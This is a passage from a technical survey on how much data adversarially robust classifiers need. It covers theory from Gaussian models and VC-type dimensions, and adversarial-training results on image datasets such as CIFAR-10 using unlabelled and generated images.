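Even with unlimited data, averaging may not give the most robust classifier, because the average converges to θ*, which minimises standard error but may not minimise robust error. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) analyses a learner that aims to minimise robust error directly. It starts from a formula by Bhagoji and colleagues for the best robust classifier when the class centres are known. If the noise is the same in every direction and the adversary can change each attribute by ε, the formula moves each coordinate of the centre towards zero by ε, stopping at zero, and uses the results as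 weights.

This makes no difference to the predictions when every coordinate of θ* is 1 or −1, because all the weights shrink equally. But suppose there are 50 attributes with noise of size 1, ε = 0.1, and the positive class is centred at 1.1 on the first attribute and 0.1 on the others. The adversary can erase the signal in the last 49 attributes, so the best robust classifier ignores them and has a robust error of 15.9%. The averaging classifier keeps using them, so its robust error levels off at about 19.9% as it gets more data, although its standard error is 9.6%, compared with 13.6% for the best robust classifier.

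Two problems with the same standard distance between the classes can differ in how hard they are to learn robustly. Dan and colleagues compare two problems whose centres are both six noise units from the origin. In the first, the signal is spread evenly over all d attributes, and in the second, it is all in the first attribute. If ε is 6/√d, the adversary can erase the signal in the first problem, so the lowest robust error is 50%. In the second, it can hardly reduce the signal, and the lowest robust error is about one in a billion for large d.

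They therefore measure difficulty by the distance r between the class centres, in units of noise, after the adversary has moved them as close together as it can. For any r bounded away from zero, they proved that the best achievable gap between the learner's robust error and the lowest possible robust error is of order

e^(−r²/8) · d/n

up to lower-order terms in r. Without an adversary, the same formula holds with the original distance between the centres, so robust learning behaves like standard learning with the classes closer together. The result allows unknown and correlated noise and many kinds of perturbation, and an efficient algorithm achieves the rate.

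Suppose that each class centre is three noise units from the origin and that the adversary can move each input up to one unit in any direction. The distance between the centres effectively falls from 6 to 4, and e^(−r²/8) rises by a factor of e^2.5. Ignoring the lower-order terms, the learner needs about 12 times as many examples to come equally close to the best possible error. If the adversary can move inputs only a third of a unit, the factor is about 2.6. When the centres are far apart and the perturbations are large, the factor can grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

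These rates apply to a later stage of learning than the gap Schmidt and colleagues found. Dan and colleagues' algorithm estimates how the noise in different attributes is correlated and inverts the resulting matrix, which requires more examples than attributes. In the earlier case, 117 examples were enough for 100 million attributes because the noise was known to be independent across attributes.

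The formula for the best robust classifier also shows how far averaging is from optimal with few examples. If the coordinates of θ* are drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, the lower-bound proof gives their exact distribution conditional on the examples, and applying the formula to that distribution gives the best predictor. With σ = 50 and ε = 0.25, the best learner needs about 37 examples for a robust error of 1%, while averaging needs 117. The best learner gives zero weight to the roughly 96% of attributes whose estimated averages are within ε of zero. For very large d, its advantage grows in proportion to log d, so for random θ* the logarithm in the lower bound reflects a real reduction in the number of examples needed.

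The survey *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) describes a result by Bhattacharjee and colleagues for linear classifiers on separated classes. The gap between standard and robust learning grows in proportion to the number of attributes when the adversary can move inputs about as far as the distance between the classes, and disappears when the classes are much farther apart than that. The Gaussian example behaves similarly at small ε. With σ = 50, the one-example classifier has robust error below 1% for any ε up to about 0.01.

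### When more data makes robust training worse

All the learners above improve with more data, but some methods of robust training can do worse. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied how robustly trained classifiers perform on unperturbed test inputs. More training data always helps when the adversary is weak, but eventually hurts when it is strong, possibly after a short initial improvement. With an adversary of intermediate strength, the test loss can fall, rise and then fall again as the training set grows.

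An example with a single attribute shows how more data can hurt. Suppose the attribute averages 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with noise of size 2, and the adversary can change it by up to 1.5. The learner chooses a weight between −1 and 1 to maximise the average score of the correct label after the worst perturbation. It therefore uses a weight of 1 if its estimate of the positive class's average is above 1.5, −1 if it is below −1.5, and 0 otherwise.

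| Training examples | Chance of weight 1 | Chance of weight −1 | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 11% | 0.296 |
| 4 | 31% | 0.6% | 0.302 |
| 16 | 16% | almost 0 | 0.159 |
| 100 | 0.6% | almost 0 | 0.006 |

A positive weight helps on unperturbed inputs, but the learner becomes less likely to use it as its estimate approaches the true average of 1. With enough data, the learner stops using the attribute, which is correct because the adversary can reverse the attribute's signal. A learner trained on a small sample does better on unperturbed inputs only because noise sometimes makes the attribute look more robust than it is.

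The target is sensitive in this example because the adversary can move the centre of each class across the boundary. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, the adversary is too weak to do that, and a predictor with almost no robust error exists. If the adversary in the single-attribute example could change the attribute by only 0.5, the average weight would rise from 0.37 with one training example to 0.99 with 100.

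## Arbitrary hypothesis classes and an adversary

The theory in this section assumes much less than the Gaussian model, where the learner knew what kind of distribution produced the data. The hypothesis class H can contain any rules, the perturbation set U(x) can contain any altered versions of x, and a guarantee has to hold for every distribution of inputs. A prediction on an altered input counts as wrong if it differs from the label of the original. As in the earlier sections on standard learning, ε is the acceptable error.

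Until the final parts of the section, the data are robustly realisable, meaning that some rule in H correctly labels every altered version of every input that occurs. The target is then perfectly insensitive on the data, and the learner knows this in advance.

### Why the learner may have to leave the class

The obvious way to learn a robust rule is to pick one from H that correctly labels every altered version of every training input. Adversarial training, the usual method for neural networks, approximates this. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that choosing a rule from H this way can fail even when H has VC dimension 1.

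The construction uses 300 inputs whose perturbation sets don't overlap. Each rule has weak spots in 100 of these sets, where it labels a single altered input in each negative, and it labels everything else positive. There is one rule for every choice of 100 perturbation sets, and no two rules share a negative point. The VC dimension is 1 because no two points can receive all four combinations of labels.

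Suppose that only 200 of the 300 inputs occur, equally often and always with a positive label. Every rule has a standard error of zero, so standard learning needs no data. One rule also has a robust error of zero, because its weak spots all belong to the 100 inputs that never occur. To find that rule, a proper learner has to work out which inputs never occur. After 100 random examples, it has typically seen 79 different inputs. It can choose a rule whose weak spots all lie among the 221 inputs it has not seen, but 121 of those occur, so the rule's robust error averages about 27%. Proper learners with more examples fail in the same way on larger versions of the construction. Montasser and colleagues combined all the versions into one class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples.

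An improper learner can solve the 300-input problem by taking the majority vote of any three different rules. At most one of the three labels any given point negative, so the majority label is always positive and the robust error is zero.

The construction needs a huge number of altered inputs because each rule must have its own. If the adversary has at most k options for each input, fitting the training data robustly does work. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) shows that the relevant complexity is at most of order log k times the VC dimension. The log k factor can still be large. If an adversary can raise, lower or leave unchanged each of 784 pixels, k is 3^784 and log₂ k is about 1,243.

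### The number of labelled examples

Montasser and colleagues also proved that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable if the learner may step outside it. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their 2019 bound on the number of labelled examples was

(VC · VC* + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where VC* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of rules whose answers can form every possible pattern as the input varies. It enters because their learner takes a majority vote that must be right on every altered version of every training input, and about VC* rules are enough for that. Each rule depends on a number of training examples proportional to VC, so VC · VC* examples are enough to describe the whole vote. As with compressed neural networks, a short description limits overfitting.

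VC* can be as large as 2^(VC+1) − 1, which made the bound exponential in the VC dimension. For a class of VC dimension 10, VC* can be 2,047 and the product of the two 20,470. For linear classifiers, VC* is about equal to the VC dimension, so the bound was only quadratic.

Two papers removed this factor in 2026. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and shortly afterwards Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved that the number of labelled examples needed is at most of order

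(VC + ln(1/δ)) / ε

for every perturbation set. This is the same as the optimal bound for standard learning, up to a constant factor. Both learners use bagging, which trains many rules on random parts of the sample and takes a majority vote.

The learner finds a rule that robustly fits each subset of the m examples, then predicts by a vote of all these rules. In their proof, Hanneke and Shaeiri leave out one example at a time and check whether a vote of the rules trained on subsets of the others is robustly correct on it. If the vote fails on q of the m examples, then for each of these they fix one altered input that the vote misclassifies.

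For each of these q examples, at least half of the subsets that omit it, and so at least a quarter of all subsets, produce a rule that is wrong on that example's altered input. By counting, at least 1/16 of all subsets produce a rule that is wrong on q/5 or more of the altered inputs. When q is at least d, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns of right and wrong answers on q points. So some pattern with at least q/5 errors must come from at least 1/(16(eq/d)^d) of all subsets.

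But a rule trained on an example is right on all of its altered versions. Every subset that produces this pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most a share 2^(−q/5) of all subsets do so. Hence

2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d

and since the left side grows much faster than the right, q is at most 60d. A fresh example is as likely to fool the vote as any of the m examples was when left out, so the expected robust error is at most about 60d/m. For a class of VC dimension 10, 12,000 examples are enough to bring it down to 5%.

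This is consistent with the Gaussian model, where robustness raised the number of examples needed from one to 117. Robustness can make an easy distribution harder to learn while the number of examples stays within the worst-case bound. Linear classifiers with 100 million attributes have a VC dimension of about 100 million, so that bound is in the billions.

The exponential factor can still appear in the number of rules the learner has to train. Montasser's learner trains a number of rules proportional to VC*, and he proved that for some classes, any learner that relies on a procedure for fitting data robustly must use it at least VC* times, however many examples it has. At VC dimension 10, that can mean 2,047 training runs, whereas in standard learning a majority vote of three rules is enough.

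### Measuring what the adversary leaves

The VC dimension doesn't depend on the adversary, so it can greatly overstate how hard it is to learn an insensitive target. Suppose H contains every way of labelling 1,000 photographs and a blank image, and the adversary can replace any photograph with the blank image. If the target is robust on all the photographs that occur, it must give each of them the same label as the blank image, so one labelled example reveals the label of them all. Without the robustness assumption, the calculation from the section on linear classifiers gives about 2,300 examples for an expected error of 5%.

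The VC_U dimension, which appeared there as a measure of margin, captures this difference because it counts only points whose whole perturbation sets the class can label in every way. In the photograph example, VC_U is 1 and the VC dimension is 1,001.

VC_U is at most the VC dimension. Each perturbation set U(x) contains x, so rules that label the perturbation sets in every possible way also label the points x in every possible way.

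Montasser and colleagues introduced VC_U in 2019, under another name, as a candidate for the number that determines how many examples robust learning needs. They found that it can be far too small. For example, suppose inputs lie on a line and an adversary can shift each one by up to 1. The left inputs are at 0, 10, 20 and so on, and each is paired with a right input two units after it, at 2, 12, 22 and so on. The adversary can move both members of a pair to their midpoint, so 0 and 2 can both become 1.

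Each rule in the class can label each midpoint either way. Away from the midpoints, every rule labels points less than 1 from a left input positive, other points within 1 of a right input negative, and all remaining points positive. (The formula in the 2019 paper has two signs reversed, so this version follows the accompanying explanation.) The midpoints can have any combination of labels, so the VC dimension is infinite. But VC_U is zero, since no perturbation set can be entirely positive under one rule and entirely negative under another.

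Suppose there are 10,000 equally common pairs, and a coin toss has decided which member of each pair occurs. A robust predictor must give each pair's midpoint the same label as the member that occurs. If a pair has not appeared in the sample, the learner can only guess the midpoint's label, so it needs about 23,000 examples for an expected robust error of 5%, as with the 10,000 single-attribute inputs. With infinitely many pairs, no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution.

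The robust shattering dimension, RS_U, accounts for this difficulty. A class robustly shatters the points z₁, …, z_k if two conditions hold:

- For each zᵢ there are two inputs, xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻, that the adversary can turn into zᵢ.
- For every choice of signs, some rule gives the chosen sign to the whole perturbation set of the matching input: positive on U(xᵢ⁺) or negative on U(xᵢ⁻), for all i at once.

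RS_U is the size of the largest such set. The midpoints satisfy both conditions, so in this example RS_U is infinite. In general,

VC_U ≤ RS_U ≤ VC

The first inequality holds because xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ may be the same input, and the second holds because the rules label the points zᵢ in every possible way. Montasser and colleagues proved that robust learning from labelled examples alone needs at least on the order of (RS_U + ln(1/δ))/ε examples.

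### Fewer labels for an insensitive target

In the example with pairs, every rule labels the left inputs positive and the right inputs negative, so there is nothing to learn for standard error, and all the difficulty is in learning to be robust. Attias and colleagues showed that, in general, VC_U determines the number of labels needed for standard error up to logarithmic factors.

The argument is simplest if the learner knows which inputs can occur. It can then discard every rule that gives two different labels within the perturbation set of any of these inputs. The target survives, since it is robust on the data. On the inputs that occur, the remaining rules have VC dimension at most VC_U, because any labelling of these inputs by a remaining rule is also a labelling of their whole perturbation sets. An ordinary learner therefore needs on the order of

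(VC_U + ln(1/δ)) / ε

labels. Its robust error equals its standard error, because the remaining rules never change their answer within a perturbation set.

If the learner doesn't know which inputs occur, it can't discard a rule for being sensitive, since the rule may be sensitive only on inputs that never appear. Attias and colleagues instead replace each rule h with a partial version that is undefined where h is sensitive. The partial version agrees with h on x if h gives the same label to all of U(x), and otherwise takes the value ⋆, which always counts as a mistake. A set of such rules is a partial concept class. Its VC dimension counts only labellings without ⋆, so here it equals VC_U. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues had shown in 2021 that partial classes are learnable whenever this dimension is finite.

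To predict the label of a new input x, one such learner combines x with its n − 1 training inputs and lists every labelling of these n inputs that some rule in H can give robustly. It connects any two labellings that differ on exactly one input, then directs each connection so that at most VC_U connections lead away from any labelling. If the training labels leave both labels possible for x, the two remaining labellings are connected, and the learner chooses the one the connection points to.

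The learner is wrong only if this connection leads away from the true labelling. Each of the n inputs is equally likely to be the new one, and at most VC_U of them would cause a mistake if they were, so the expected error is at most VC_U/n. For linear classifiers with a margin of 0.1, VC_U is at most 100, so 1,999 training examples (n = 2,000) are enough for an expected error of 5%, compared with 2,000 from the perceptron bound. The perceptron is much faster, but this argument works for any class and any kind of perturbation.

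For a guarantee with probability 1 − δ, Attias and colleagues give a bound of order

(VC_U / ε) · log²(VC_U / ε) + ln(1/δ) / ε

on the number of labelled examples. They also prove a lower bound that matches it except for the squared logarithm. The learner needs no unlabelled inputs, and the VC dimension can be infinite. Without the assumption of robustness, no learner can guarantee success across the whole class with fewer than order VC/ε labels. This is the most general theorem in favour of the idea that insensitive concepts are easier to learn, and it has the lower bound that a claim of real savings requires.

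The saving depends on VC_U being smaller than the VC dimension, which it often isn't. Linear classifiers through the origin with 50 attributes have VC dimension 50. With a margin of 0.1, their VC_U is also 50, because the margin only limits it to 100. In the ten-dimensional grid from the section on gaps, every labelling is insensitive, so VC_U equals the VC dimension. Thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1, and their VC_U is also 1 for shifts of any size.

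A learner must also use the assumption correctly. In the photograph example, a rule could be robustly correct on 100 training photographs and still mislabel the other 900, because nothing in the training data forces it to be robust on them. By keeping only rules that are robust on exactly two thirds of the inputs, Attias and colleagues built classes with a VC_U of 1 on which no proper learner achieves even low standard error.

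### From low standard error to low robust error

A learner that knows only a partial class can still return a predictor that is sensitive to perturbations, because its guarantee covers the original inputs and not the altered ones. Attias and colleagues therefore use it only to label more data. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Replace every rule in H with its partial version.
2. Use the labelled examples to learn a predictor h₁ with standard error of at most ε/3.
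3. Use h₁ to label a large sample of unlabelled inputs.
4. Train a robust learner on these inputs and return its predictor, h₂.

Step 4 needs an agnostic robust learner, one whose robust error is close to the best in H, because some of the labels from h₁ are wrong.

Suppose the acceptable robust error is 6%. The first predictor, h₁, then mislabels at most 2% of inputs. The target has zero robust error on the true labels, so its robust error on the labels from h₁ is at most 2%. The robust learner in step 4 adds at most 2 percentage points, so h₂ has a robust error of at most 4% on the labels from h₁. Those labels are wrong for at most 2% of inputs, so the robust error of h₂ on the true labels is at most 6%.

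Only step 2 uses true labels, so the number of labels needed depends on VC_U. In the example with 10,000 pairs, the learner needs no labels, because every rule in the class agrees on them. But it still needs about 23,000 unlabelled inputs to find out which member of each pair occurs. Attias and colleagues prove that a learner that doesn't know the input distribution needs at least on the order of RS_U/ε examples in total, labelled and unlabelled.

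In 2022, their upper bound on the number of unlabelled inputs was of order VC · VC*/ε, up to logarithmic factors, because it relied on the 2019 robust learner. Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner would reduce it. If the best rule in H has robust error η, their learner exceeds η by at most a constant times

√(η(VC + ln(1/δ))/m) + (VC + ln(1/δ))/m

In step 4, η is at most ε/3, so a number of unlabelled inputs of order (VC + ln(1/δ))/ε is enough.

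The algorithm resembles self-training in the Gaussian model, where a non-robust classifier labelled the data used to train a robust one. This is how unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels needed for low robust error far more than for low standard error, as noted in the section on gaps.

### When no rule is perfectly robust

The guarantee becomes weaker if even the best rule in H has a robust error η above zero. With on the order of VC_U/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors, the same four steps guarantee a robust error of only

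3η + ε

The first predictor, h₁, can now mislabel a share η of the inputs. The best rule also has a robust error of η, so it can disagree with h₁'s labels on up to 2η of the inputs. The final predictor does about as well on those labels, and the errors in the labels can add another η. If the best rule has a robust error of 10%, the final predictor's robust error is guaranteed to be at most 30% plus ε. Attias and colleagues leave open what the lowest achievable error is with so few labels.

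Reaching η + ε can require many more labels. Attias and colleagues state a lower bound of order (RS_U + ln(1/δ))/ε², even for a learner that knows the input distribution. Their proof is only a sketch, and its distributions differ in how often each input occurs, so such a learner could tell them apart by that difference. A different example confirms that the number of labels can grow with RS_U, but it doesn't confirm how that number depends on ε.

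Now suppose that both members of each of the 10,000 pairs occur, and that the left one is twice as common as the right. Right inputs are always negative. Left inputs are positive in a random 80% of the pairs and negative in the rest, and a learner can tell which only from labels. The best rule in the class classifies the left input correctly in the first group and the right input correctly in the second, for a robust error of 40%. Without a label for a pair's left input, a learner's average robust error on that pair is at least 47%. With the label, it can average 27%, because it may classify both members of a pair as negative, which no rule in H does. It therefore needs left-input labels from a third of the pairs to match the best rule. Doubling the number of pairs would double the number of labels needed, although VC_U would still be zero.

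The learner can avoid the factor of three if it may use labelled examples in proportion to the full VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that it can reach a robust error of η + ε with on the order of (VC + ln(1/δ))/ε² labelled examples, which is again the optimal number for standard learning.

### Allowing slightly larger perturbations

Another way to make robust learning easier is to weaken the benchmark. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022), an adversary can move an input by a distance of up to r, and the learner must do nearly as well as the best rule in H does against an adversary with a slightly larger reach, (1 + τ)r. If r = 1 and τ = 0.1, the learner's error under shifts of up to 1 is compared with the best rule's error under shifts of up to 1.1.

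The paper first analyses methods that train on randomly perturbed inputs and average the resulting predictor's answers near each new input. Its bound for these methods is proportional to the VC dimension times (1 + 1/τ) raised to a power of the order of the data's doubling dimension. If τ is 0.1 and the doubling dimension and the exponent are both ten, the exponential factor is about 26 billion. A second, more complicated learner replaces this factor with the doubling dimension times ln(1 + 1/τ), which is about 24 for the same values.

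Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, found a much simpler learner with a similar bound. It picks a rule from H that fits the training data robustly at the larger radius. To label a new input, it takes a majority vote over the labels that rule gives in a small ball around the input. This solves the problem of the 300 inputs, where every rule had isolated weak spots, because a single negative point doesn't affect a majority vote over a ball. They also proved that proper learners can fail even with tolerance, and even for a class of VC dimension 1, so the vote is necessary.

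But the weaker benchmark can make the guarantee empty. In the example with pairs, the perturbation sets of the left and right inputs just touch. If the adversary's reach grows from 1 to 1.1, each set extends into the region with the opposite label, and every rule's robust error on these inputs rises to 100%, which any predictor can match.

The 2026 bounds on labelled examples are better than these because they don't need tolerance and don't depend on the dimension of the space. Tolerance may still save computation. When the data are robustly realisable at the larger radius, the learner trains one rule instead of a number proportional to VC*. Ashtiani and colleagues also use tolerance to simplify the semi-supervised algorithm, with a comparable number of labels.

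### Using the perturbation sets of new inputs

The bounds based on the VC dimension give no guarantee for classes where it is infinite, but some of these classes are robustly learnable. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, give the example of half-spaces with infinitely many attributes and an adversary who can change all but the first d of them. The learner can ignore the attributes that the adversary controls and learn from a number of examples proportional to d.

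To do this, it needs information about how the adversary can alter inputs outside the training set. The paper calls a learner local if it has access only to the perturbation sets of its training inputs. Adversarial training is local because it only generates altered versions of the training data.

Local learners can fail on problems that a learner who knows all the perturbation sets can solve without data. Suppose there are 3,000 positive inputs, each paired with a negative one, and every rule in H labels all of these correctly. Each pair also has a third point between its members, which H can label either way. The adversary can reach this point from only one member of the pair, chosen by a coin toss. A learner that knows all the perturbation sets can give the point that member's label, but a local learner has to guess for every pair missing from its sample. With 1,000 examples, the local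 learner's robust error averages about 18%, and any fixed number of examples is too few for a large enough version of the problem. The two bagging methods are also local, so they need a finite VC dimension.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro found a dimension that determines exactly which classes are robustly learnable when the learner knows every perturbation set. They consider all data sets of n labelled examples that some rule in H can label robustly. They connect two data sets if they differ in only one example, the two differing examples have opposite labels, and the adversary can turn both into the same input z. A learner that has seen the n − 1 shared examples and must label z can't tell which data set z came from, so either label will be wrong for one of them.

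A learner therefore amounts to choosing one side of every connection. The dimension is the largest n for which there is a finite collection of data sets such that, however the sides are chosen, at least one data set is on the unchosen side for a third or more of its examples. A class is robustly learnable if and only if this dimension is finite, and the number of labelled examples needed is proportional to the dimension, up to logarithmic factors.

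The authors conjectured that the dimension is at most a constant times the VC dimension, and Montasser's 2026 result proves it. The dimension is difficult to calculate because it involves every possible data set. They also proposed a simpler dimension that doesn't require considering every choice of sides, but Hanneke and Shaeiri still list it as an open question whether this gives the right number of examples for each class and perturbation set. RS_U would be simpler still. It is a proven lower bound on the number of examples needed for robust learning from labelled examples, but Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro conjecture that the true number can be arbitrarily larger.

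## Image classifiers trained to withstand small pixel changes

Xiong and colleagues found in their survey that most experiments on robustness and data use images. The adversary can usually change every colour value in an image by a small amount. For CIFAR-10, the usual limit is 8 of 255 brightness steps, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Robust accuracy is 100% minus the robust error. Nobody can test every allowed change to an image, so researchers search for harmful ones. The most common attack, projected gradient descent, changes the image in small steps that each increase the network's loss, while keeping the total change within the limit. AutoAttack, the standard test for the RobustBench leaderboard, combines four attacks. A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*,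 re-examined a method that adds random noise to its inputs and had a reported robust accuracy of 46%. An attack that accounted for the noise reduced that figure to 17.3%.

### Distances between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four datasets. For each training image, they found the distance to the closest training image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any single colour value. If this distance is always more than twice the adversary's limit, the perturbation sets of differently labelled images don't overlap. A rule that labels every altered image by its closest class then makes no robust errors on those images.

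The table shows the smallest distances they found and the robust accuracy of networks they trained on attacked images (adversarial training). SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains some of ImageNet's categories.

| Dataset | Adversary's limit | Smallest distance between classes | Robust accuracy on training images | Robust accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
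| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 99.9% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 79.9% | 54.2% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 90.5% | 82.3% |

The smallest distance between training images of different classes is at least three times the limit on pixel changes in every dataset, once a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels are left out. Test images are about as far from training images of other classes. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy are compatible in principle on these datasets, and that current training methods cause the trade-off between them.

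But as in the Gaussian model, a robust classifier can exist without being learnable from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this in an extreme form. For any number of training examples, it constructs a family of problems, each with a perfectly robust classifier. A learner can easily find a linear rule with perfect standard accuracy, yet every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%.

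The distances are also a poor guide to how complicated the boundary between the classes is. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and two images are at least 0.212 apart if any one of those values differs by that much. Unrelated photographs nearly always differ by more, whatever they show. As in the grid example from the section on gaps, any labelling of points that far apart is insensitive, including labellings that are very hard to learn. The classes are about equally far apart in MNIST and CIFAR-10 relative to the adversary's limit (7.4 and 6.8 times the limit), but robust test accuracy is 97% on MNIST and 44% on CIFAR-10.

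### Robustness that does not carry over to new images

The CIFAR-10 network in the table withstood attacks on 93% of its training images, so the main problem was with new images. Schmidt and colleagues found the same pattern in 2018. Their network fitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set even under attack, but its accuracy on test images was about 87% without an attack and only 47% under attack.

To test how robustness depends on the amount of data, researchers trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with each larger subset containing the smaller ones. For every subset, they trained against adversaries of several strengths and recorded the best test accuracy at each attack strength, so that the results would depend more on the data than on any one choice of settings.

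On all three datasets, reaching a given level of robust accuracy required many more images than reaching the same level of standard accuracy. The difference is clearest on SVHN because it has more than 600,000 training images. Standard accuracy there levelled off well before robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, no method known at the time had a robust accuracy above 50%, even against a mild adversary, so the experiment could not show how many images would be enough.

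MNIST's pixels are nearly all black or white, much like the attributes in Schmidt and colleagues' binary model. To try to reduce the training data needed for robustness, the researchers used this property and replaced the network's first layer with two fixed filters. One subtracts ε from each pixel's brightness and turns negative results into zero, so a black pixel still gives zero if an adversary brightens it by up to ε. The other subtracts 1 − ε, so only nearly white pixels give a positive result.

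With these filters, networks needed significantly fewer images to become robust. Adding them, with no other change to the network or its training, brought robustness close to the best published result at a limit of 0.1. The original network could have learned the same filters, so the new layer only narrowed the set of rules the network could express. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, the filters made no significant difference.

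### Extra images without labels

A network can make a robust error either because it misclassifies the original image or because an attack changes its answer. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 network with 87% standard accuracy and 46% robust accuracy. It gets 13% of images wrong before any attack, and attacks cause errors on another 41%. Checking whether an attack changes a prediction doesn't require the true label, so unlabelled images can help reduce the larger part of the error.

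They tested this by keeping the labels of only a few training images. On CIFAR-10, they used 4,000 labelled images and up to 32,000 unlabelled ones. On SVHN, they used 1,000 labelled images and up to 60,000 unlabelled ones. They used self-training, as in the Gaussian model, but trained the final network on attacked versions of all the images. The best variant also penalised the network whenever an attack changed its prediction on an unlabelled image. The robust accuracies were:

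| Dataset | Few labels only | Few labels plus unlabelled images | All images labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |

By these figures, the unlabelled images provided 94% of the benefit of full labelling on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN, slightly less than the "over 95%" the paper reports. However, these images were unusually suitable because they came from the original training sets, so people had already checked that each one belonged to one of the ten classes.

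CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger collection that mostly shows other things. Carmon and colleagues used a classifier trained on CIFAR-10's labels to select from it 500,000 new images that resembled the ten categories, so the selection required no new labels.

Robust self-training on the 50,000 labelled and 500,000 selected images gave a robust accuracy of 62.5%. TRADES, the robust training method it builds on, had reached 55.4% without the extra images. Standard accuracy also improved, from 84.9% to 89.7%. But more images do not make a network robust unless it is trained for robustness. Ordinary self-training on the same images gave a standard accuracy of 96.4% but a robust accuracy of zero.

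Carmon and colleagues used SVHN to measure how much extra images improve robustness with and without their labels. They started with 73,000 labelled images and added 531,000 more from the same dataset, with the labels removed. Robust accuracy rose by 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the type of robustness. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point, so nearly all of the benefit came from the images.

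Uesato and colleagues also used images, which they describe as uncurated, from 80 Million Tiny Images. They improved the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.6% to 56.3%, measured under a stronger attack than in their other experiments.

### Generated images

Since 2021, much of the progress has come from adding generated images to adversarial training, as Gowal and colleagues (2021) and Wang and colleagues (2023) did. The images come from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Such a model can start from pure noise and generate new images like those it was trained on. It can also generate images of a requested class, so they come with labels.

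The table compares their results with three later ones. All are for CIFAR-10, with pixel changes limited to 8/255, and were evaluated with AutoAttack. The count in the third column includes repeats, with 50,000 images per pass.

| Year | Different generated images | Images processed in training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 100 million | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.11% |
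| 2023 | 50 million | 100 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million | 500 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | 50 million | 500 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| 2026 | 50 million | 100 million | 95.13% | 72.03% |

The 2024 result comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The 2025 result, the highest in the table, comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), which also compiles the figures for 2021 and 2023. Wu, Song and colleagues used a vision transformer, while the three earlier networks were WideResNets, the usual choice for this task. Huang and colleagues used a smaller vision transformer for the 2026 result.

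Wu and colleagues also varied the share of generated images in training. Under a somewhat weaker attack, robust accuracy was 56.9% with real images alone, 62.6% with 10% generated images, 73.8% with 90% and 73.6% with generated images alone.

Wang and colleagues' diffusion model, which also generated the images for the 2025 result, was trained on no real images beyond CIFAR-10's training set. For sample complexity, the generator and the classifier can therefore count as a single learner with 50,000 labelled examples. With the same examples, the best robust accuracy rose from 47% in 2018 to 75% in 2025, so CIFAR-10 contained enough data for much more robustness than anyone could get from it in 2018. Schmidt and colleagues had suggested that it might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. That may still be true of the methods they used, but it is not true of learning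 methods in general.

Generated images probably help because a network can memorise how to withstand attacks on 50,000 images much more easily than on 50 million. The benefit diminishes as more images are added. In Huang and colleagues' comparison of similar WideResNets, robust accuracy was 55.3% without generated images, 63.4% with one million and 67.3% with 20 million. The networks with more images also trained for longer, which may explain part of the increase.

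Huang and colleagues also used the diffusion model to guide the classifier's training. As the diffusion model removes noise from an image, its inner layers compute a numerical description of what the image contains. They trained the classifier to compute a similar description from an attacked version of the image. This raised robust accuracy by 2.4 percentage points when training used no generated images and by 0.7 points when it used 50 million. Replacing the diffusion model with a network trained to classify noisy images made robust accuracy lower than with no guidance, so the gain did not come simply from working with noisy images.

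On ImageNet, the usual limit on pixel changes is 4/255. Huang and colleagues started with a network pre-trained without labels on other images. Adversarial training on ImageNet photographs gave it a robust accuracy of 49.4%. Adding 4 million generated images raised this to 54.3%, and adding guidance from the diffusion model raised it to 56.4%, with a standard accuracy of 76.3%. These results also depend on the images used in pre-training.

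### Model size and training

Bartoldson and colleagues studied the effects of data and model size together. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted formulas such as

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

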